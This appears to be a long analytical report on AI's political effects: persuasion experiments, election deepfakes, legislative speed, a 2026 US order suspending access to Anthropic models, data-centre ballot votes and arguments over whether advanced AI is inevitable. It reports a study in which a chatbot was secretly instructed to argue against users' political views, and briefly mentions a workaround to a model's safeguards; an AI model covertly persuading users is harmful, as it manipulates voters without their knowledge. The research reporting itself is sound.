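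Tailoring arguments to an individual added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect on average, while telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers also built a tool that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies. It raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A government or company with the biggest model therefore has less of an advantage in persuasion than it might have in hacking or weapons research.

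A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on attitudes remained, so a shift of 9 points would shrink to between 3 and 4. A shift of that size from a nine-minute conversation would still interest any campaign.

Chatbots can also argue for candidates. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, called the effects striking. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, and most people never argue about politics with a chatbot.

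Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether AI can change people's political views when they don't know it is trying to. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

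| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a referendum | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation appears to be about ten times as powerful, but the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. If that effect faded as GPT-4o's did, between 0.13 and 0.15 would remain after a month, roughly four times the hidden effect.

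Hidden persuasion failed partly because only a third of the target group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks. The share reached only 60% even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Among people who did hear the chatbot's argument, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also noticed the persuasion, rated the chatbot as more biased, and were less willing to keep using it.

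A small effect could still matter if a company applied it to a whole country. If half of all voters used one chatbot and it moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates would change by one percentage point. Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by 1.7 points. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a polarised election than on basic income, and their estimate of one point is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade, as a determined company might.

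The opportunity is greatest when users raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that elections and voting came up in only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But a voter who asked about the ballot in just one of 200 conversations during a campaign would produce about the same share. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. The experiment did not test slanted answers to direct questions, which would reach far more people than the share of political conversations suggests.

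### What happened in elections

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) had little visible effect on elections in 2024, although many commentators had expected them to be disruptive. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral AI-generated items across that summer's British, French and EU elections. Of nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the American presidential race, 6% involved generative AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI manipulation of elections had not happened, based mainly on a review of 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that making misinformation had never been the hard part, and that AI doesn't make it any cheaper to distribute.

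Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the September 11 attacks.

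Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The results rule out a decisive effect but not a modest one. Republicans would still have lost heavily if the ads had moved every race by half a point, and nobody can observe the same election without the ads.

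Covert efforts have also become more sophisticated. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. A researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) said that legitimate outlets were publishing the work. This partly answers the point about distribution, since real newspapers distributed the stories for the operatives. Some campaign consultants now get around the problem another way, by advising candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them, for example by tracking which sources the models cite.

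People now try to manipulate elections with AI on a large scale, so the claim that such manipulation has not materialised is out of date. However, nobody has shown that these attempts changed an election result.

### Power between states

A country that develops much better AI than its rivals could break into their networks, design weapons faster and eventually outgrow them economically. Access to AI is already an instrument of state power. In June 2026, the US government ordered all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models suspended, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

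A lead matters more when progress is faster. If a takeoff compressed three years of AI progress into one, the four-month lag of Chinese models would equal a year of progress at the old pace. If it compressed ten years into one, which Davidson and Houlden consider possible but less likely, the lag would equal more than three years.

A lead in AI research doesn't immediately become a military lead, because armed forces have to build, test and learn to use new weapons, and a rival with nuclear missiles remains dangerous throughout. Hacking involves fewer of these delays. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to change how governments work internally, because a state that insists on human judgement in defence or administration may fear falling behind one that doesn't. That fear could weaken the safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend.

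### How AI could help democracies

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Those trials, like the others, probably exaggerate the everyday effect, because people who believe a conspiracy theory seldom ask a chatbot to talk them out of it.

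In tests by the Brennan Center between February and August 2026, chatbots consistently disputed false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. However, most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

AI models are also becoming more accurate sources for voters. CyberScoop describes a study in which two models' error rates on election questions fell to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But their answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, and the models linked to a state election website in fewer than 40% of answers.

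AI could also help officials run elections more cheaply and make voting more accessible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that officials lack the money and expertise to make much use of it. Campaigns spent $187 million on AI advertising, so they are likely to advance their use of AI faster than election officials do unless governments pay for officials to use it.

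### Whether institutions adapt in time

The record of political forecasts supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for building resilience over trying to predict each danger. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. Readers who trust his technical forecasts should therefore be more cautious about predictions of coups.

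American institutions also came through the midterms better than many officials had feared. The threatened federal interference, which had nothing to do with AI, did not happen on election day. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, asks whether to credit the courts, election officials' preparations or a defeat too large to contest. Of the three, only the courts and the preparations can also protect a close election.

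Defences against foreign influence can also weaken. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government was cooperating less with states and technology companies before the midterms, while AI was making foreign influence easier.

Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. For example, journalists can expose a deceptive advertisement or a biased chatbot, and voters can react before the next election. Resilience works less well against a successful coup, because the new rulers would control the institutions that are supposed to respond. The good record of elections so far is therefore only weak evidence about coups.

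### Forecasts of backsliding and major harm

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would class as authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are classed that way now. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected little change. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

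Those eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If each had the same independent chance of becoming authoritarian, a 25% chance of losing at least two would imply about a 12% chance for each. The same assumption gives a 6% chance of losing at least three, close to the experts' 5%, so their two answers are roughly consistent. Countries influence one another, which would lower the figure for each, but the forecast is still startling. The EIU puts "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states, so a democracy would have to fall below "hybrid regime" by 2040. Panellists who expected the most backsliding cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

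The panel also forecast AI-driven disasters, which matter for politics because governments often claim new powers in an emergency. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts think there is a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

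Their estimates for a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depend heavily on how fast AI advances.

| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Other experts sound far more alarmed. In a University of Queensland (2026) survey, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. That is hard to reconcile with LEAP's forecast of a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that might kill only 50 people.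 The 85% is too high as a forecast because the risks overlap and the survey assumed that nobody acts, so the Queensland figures are better for ranking dangers than for predicting them.

Democracy is also changing for reasons unrelated to AI. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) finds that democracy stabilised worldwide in 2025 after eight years of decline. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic that year. Both identify the United States as a country in decline. The EIU dates the American decline to January 2025, just after an election cycle in which researchers could identify only about $50,000 of AI-generated political advertising.

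## How quickly governments and publics respond

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that legislatures are too slow to keep up with AI. Amodei points out that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so it could start work on a bill when AI looks like a toy and pass it when AI outperforms experts in most fields.

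METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much AI advances before a law takes effect. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a law takes *t* months to come into force, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in that time.

| Time from proposal to force | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |
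| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |
| 39 months (the European Union's AI Act) | 48 times | 1,800 times |

AI capabilities may not keep improving at the current rate long enough to reach the larger projections. AI outpacing legislation is also less of a problem for some laws than for others. A list of dangerous capabilities might become outdated when a better model appears, but a duty to report accidents doesn't. And if most harm comes from deployment and deployment is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, legislators have more time than they would expect from benchmarks alone.

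Amodei concedes that regulating too early can also do harm. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Developers would have to put frontier models through testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would be subject to these rules, and the company plans to spend heavily on promoting its own legislative proposal.

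### Long stillness, then sudden change

Political scientists have found that the average speed of policy change is a poor guide to how fast policy will change after a shock. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, 1993) describes policy as mostly stable, with occasional bursts of rapid change. A small group of officials and interested companies usually controls an issue while everyone else ignores it. Change comes when the public begins to see the issue differently and opponents take it to a new venue, such as a court or a state government. American nuclear power lost its privileged position this way in the 1970s, after critics bypassed the friendly congressional committee that had overseen it.

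John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some shocks lead to laws and others don't. A problem has to attract attention when somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood favours it. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and it can close within months. By this account, advocates should draft their proposals before a crisis, because there won't be time afterwards. The theory can't predict when a window will open or whether the resulting law will be any good.

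Three earlier technologies show the difference a shock makes.

| Technology | Without a shock | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 14.5 years from the first scientific warning (June 1974) to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force (January 1989) | 28 months from the ozone-hole paper (May 1985) to the protocol's signature |
| Nuclear weapons | Nearly 25 years from Hiroshima (August 1945) to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force (March 1970) | 12 months from the Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) to a ban on most nuclear tests |
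| Aircraft | 22 years from the first powered flight (December 1903) to the first American federal aviation law (May 1926) | 26 months from a collision over the Grand Canyon (June 1956) to the law creating today's aviation regulator |

The middle column covers the whole path to binding rules, including any shocks, so the two columns overlap for ozone and nuclear weapons. National rules also came sooner than treaties. Congress put American nuclear technology under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima, and the United States banned most aerosol uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978.

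Each comparison leaves out something important about AI:

- **Ozone.** A few companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The chemicals also did the same damage per tonne at the end of the negotiations as at the beginning, while AI models would have changed several times.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Governments owned the bombs, and rivals could detect tests from far away. Private companies build AI, and a training run leaves no fallout.
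- **Aircraft.** A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI system might cause harm that nobody notices for months or can trace to a particular model.

All three cases also ended in regulation, which makes shocks seem to lead to it more reliably than they do. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers.

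### How long AI laws have taken

The table gives the dates of the main AI rules, counting from the first formal proposal.

| Rules | Proposed | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024, in stages | 39 months |
| Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 months |
| EU amendment postponing those rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
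| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Under debate by early 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | About a year |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks agreed in November 2013 | No date; draft due in late 2028 | At least 15 years |

The EU legislated on AI early, but its experience shows that passing a law is only part of the delay. Companies were to follow its rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed this date so that companies would first have the necessary technical standards and guidelines. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk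 AI system rules* notes that the rules for AI built into other products, such as machinery, will not apply until August 2028.

The EU took 39 months to pass its AI law and eight months to delay part of it, though changing a date is easier than writing a law. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026. Parliament and the member states had also adapted the original Act while they negotiated it, adding rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. Those rules applied from August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

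American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 took a year, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. Counting from the first attempt, the process took 23 months and produced a law mainly about disclosure. Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called this a first among the states.

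International rules have been slowest. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. These talks usually work by consensus, so one reluctant military power can hold them up.

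### Eighteen days in June

Executive branches can act much faster than legislatures. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the order expressly said it did not create a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

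The US government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting replies at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

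The government relaxed the order almost as quickly. On 26 June it let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls. The same week, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

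The speed of the response surprised forecasters. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the letter. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released its models. OpenAI's limited launch came closer, but it's unclear whether a government request counts as a restriction.

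It is much harder to show that the June order made anyone safer. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find flaws in software. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, the order did little to hinder foreign hackers but deprived American companies of a tool for defending their systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and outsiders could not check either side's account because the government had not published its order or its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* appeared.

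The legal basis was weak as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

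Anthropic's promises to report misuse and cooperate on future models probably matter more than the 18 days without access. But those promises depend on the same few officials, and executive policy on AI has been unstable. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the worldwide controls on AI chips and models that the Biden administration had issued four months earlier.

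### Wide concern, low priority

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulation, but few base their vote on it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of adults said guardrails on AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

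The ranking of AI among other issues depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

| Question | AI or technology | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|
| Is this among the most important issues for your vote? (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (Gallup, open-ended) | About 1% | Not comparable |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (senior congressional staff, April) | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |

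The first row comes from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), which also describes the Quinnipiac poll. The second is from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and the third from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). People who see AI on a list often say it matters, but hardly anyone brings it up unprompted. This is consistent with the failure of *AI 2027*'s prediction that public attention would rise. It also means a politician who ignores AI loses few votes today.

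Public opinion could still move quickly, because neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In July, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In Kingdon's terms, there are proposals and a sympathetic public, but no AI problem urgent enough to displace living costs from the political agenda.

Data centres are the exception. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them from the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). An earlier version of Ballotpedia's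 *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five measures for the whole year. The two counts may use different rules, but the movement clearly grew within months.

Opposition to data centres grew much as Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The public came to associate AI with large buildings that raise electricity bills, and opponents took the issue to local votes that a few thousand people could decide. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the pace of expansion among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Towns that hold such a vote usually have an unpopular project nearby, so the results exaggerate national opposition, but not by much. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults would oppose an AI data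 centre in their community.

The issue has also reached state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet. None of these measures regulates what AI models do, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

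### The president's changing tone

Trump's statements about AI changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

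His tone has changed, but this has not led to a law, and his words have been a poor guide to what his government does. It took its toughest action in June, three months before he used the word "hoax".

### Whether responses are faster, and whether fast ones work

Governments have responded to AI faster, in elapsed time, than to earlier technologies. California's law on frontier models took effect 37 months after the release of ChatGPT, while governments took more than 14 years to bring ozone-depleting chemicals under a treaty and Congress took 22 years to bring aircraft under federal law. But Congress has passed nothing comparable to California's law, and the UN is moving no faster on autonomous weapons than it did on nuclear weapons. Governments are responding faster where one official or one state legislature can act alone.

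AI progress has sped up at least as much. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so a government would now have to legislate about twice as fast to avoid falling further behind than it did before. The RAISE Act's 22 months equal about six doublings at the current pace.

Quick responses tend to deal with whatever harm people can see. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers banned the tests that spread fallout, then moved their testing underground and kept enlarging their arsenals. The votes on data centres are about bills and pollution. The EU introduced its ban on fake intimate images a year before its rules for AI in hiring and policing. These measures may do what their supporters wanted, but they do little about the loss of political power or a takeoff in AI research. The state disclosure laws come closer to addressing those dangers, but they are too new for anyone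 to know whether they have prevented an accident.

The Montreal Protocol did better because its members could strengthen it. The 1987 version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the late 1990s. Three years later, with better evidence and better substitutes, governments agreed to phase those chemicals out completely. A quick, modest law can therefore be a good start if it produces information and legislators revisit it. Amodei makes roughly this case for having begun with disclosure.

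Legislators can also speed up a response by giving a regulator standing powers in advance. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash, using authority that Congress had granted decades earlier. Nobody seriously disputed that authority, whereas the Commerce Department's was disputed in June 2026. However, the FAA had certified the aircraft and let it keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. The agency also had a clear point at which to intervene, because airlines can't carry passengers on an uncertified plane. AI companies, by contrast, can use a model for their own research before they release it, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, and a regulator with power only over releases would have no authority over that use.

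## Whether the outcome is still open to influence

Laws and public pressure matter only if the course of AI isn't already settled, and several people who build AI think it largely is. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes that remark at the start of his Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) and disputes it. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei wrote in early 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and he doubted that anyone in the race to build AI would slow it down.

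The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, go further. They hold that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order, a position philosophers call technological determinism. Two of the founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also produced the estimate of explosive growth discussed earlier.

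### Why rivals race

The best argument that advanced AI is inevitable is that it is extremely useful, that if one party stops, a rival will build it, and that nobody controls all the parties. The table shows this as a game between two countries, A and B, with invented payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

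If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither country is greedy or stupid.

Restraint becomes stable once racing alone yields less than 3 points. A treaty with penalties could achieve that. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points. Repetition can also help. Suppose each country will race forever if the other does so once. Cheating then gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if there are later rounds, so a country that expects a fast takeoff to settle the contest for good has much less reason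 to fear retaliation.

Danger changes the payoffs too. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance *x* of a disaster that gives both countries −10. Racing alone is then worth

4(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 4 − 14*x*,

which drops below 3 when *x* exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. If the disaster cost 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 1%. However, racing remains the better response to a rival who is racing anyway, because holding back doesn't remove the danger. The game now has two stable outcomes, and each country should hold back only if its confidence that the other will do so exceeds (1 − *x*) / 13*x*.

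| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Confidence in the other country needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The blogger Fernando Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* (2026) that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither wants to die. In the game, his argument holds when both countries think the danger is large, but not when they disagree about it. A government that puts the danger at 5% will race however much it trusts its rival, and a rival that knows this will race too. Good evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as diplomacy could.

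Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently holds back with a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two developers, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. How likely restraint is therefore depends heavily on how many parties could build advanced AI.

### How many could build it

Borretti counts only two countries in the AI race and two frontier companies, both in the same city, which have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. He finds it odd to call something so centralised inevitable. His count leaves out Google, but even five or six companies would be a small number. Lovely adds that the necessary chips come from an extremely concentrated industry. He suggests that governments could make cloud computing providers stop training runs that break the rules, with a threshold that affects only developers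 able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

That threshold would not keep working by itself. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the lower of the rates that Genewein and colleagues cite, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. Governments can probably hold back the most advanced models for as long as training them requires enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, but they are much less likely to keep any fixed level of ability out of reach for decades.

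### Technologies that societies have restrained

Lovely lists tempting technologies that people limited or gave up. The table sets some of his cases beside one that went badly, biological weapons.

| Technology | What happened | How it differs from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed under safety rules | The pause was short, and few companies had money at stake |
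| Human cloning | Nobody has reproduced a person this way | It offers little profit and no military advantage |
| Nuclear weapons | States abandoned most of about three dozen programmes; warheads are below 20% of their 1986 peak | The leading powers kept theirs |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them | AI has large civilian uses, but secret work would be similarly hard to spot |
| Nuclear power | Many countries restricted it, and some banned it | Its economic value is large but narrower |

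These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and useful. They don't show how often restraint works, because Lovely chose successes.

Cloning is the weakest precedent, since hardly anyone gained by breaking the rule against it. Nuclear weapons are a better one. Many analysts in the 1960s expected every country that could build a bomb to do so, and Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted one. Most states stopped because of treaties, pressure and their allies' protection. But this restraint kept other states from catching up with the leading nuclear powers and never made those powers disarm. With AI, the leaders would have to hold back.

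The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Inspectors would have had trouble telling weapons research from vaccine research, and inspectors of AI research would have similar trouble telling a forbidden experiment from a permitted one run on the same chips.

Nuclear power comes closest to AI in economic value. Borretti exaggerates in calling it "effectively illegal everywhere", because reactors supply almost a tenth of the world's electricity and China is building more. So a country can give up a valuable technology without persuading others to do the same. But giving it up can be a mistake. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, estimates that radiation from the Chernobyl accident will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.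 Countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost lives as a result.

### Believing that it is inevitable

In the game with a 10% chance of disaster, a country that thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back should hold back too. If commentators persuade it that the rival will certainly race, it should race, which brings about the race they predicted.

Something similar has happened before. Lovely points out that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it wrongly believed Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow has said it isn't clear when, or even whether, anyone would have built one otherwise. In the 1980s, fear of Japanese dominance in AI helped persuade the American government to spend $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says the programme failed even by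 its own standards.

The institute thinks that talk of AGI gives AI's present course a "veneer of inevitability". This helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse for doing nothing about the systems people already use. The institute also argued that AI models in early 2025 were shallow, but that is no longer a good description of systems that solve famous mathematical problems. Its point about inevitability doesn't depend on that, though, because even a powerful technology can depend on investors, permits and electricity.

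Still, a belief can be true even if it serves someone's interests. Lovely asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable would bother to convince others. One reason could be to get governments to prepare for it.

### Whether, when and in what form

Debates about inevitability often conflate three claims: that people can change whether advanced AI ever exists, when it arrives, and what form it takes. Someone can reject the first and accept the other two. Borretti separates whether from when by asking how many years a claim of inevitability covers. He argues that almost anything might happen within a million years, but that this is no reason to think superintelligence must arrive within ten.

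Preventing AI for ever is much harder than delaying it. Suppose an international ban has a 2% chance of failing each year. It would have an 82% chance of lasting a decade (0.98^10) but only a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98^100). So even if humanity will eventually build superintelligence, it may still be possible to stop it from arriving by 2030.

Determinists often cite simultaneous inventions, which suggest that removing one inventor makes little difference. They are little evidence of what would happen if a government banned the research or nobody wanted to fund it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, but they worked under the same laws and hoped for the same customers. Lovely offers some evidence against determinism. The computing power needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, existed more than a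 decade earlier, but nobody used it for that because nobody knew it was worth doing.

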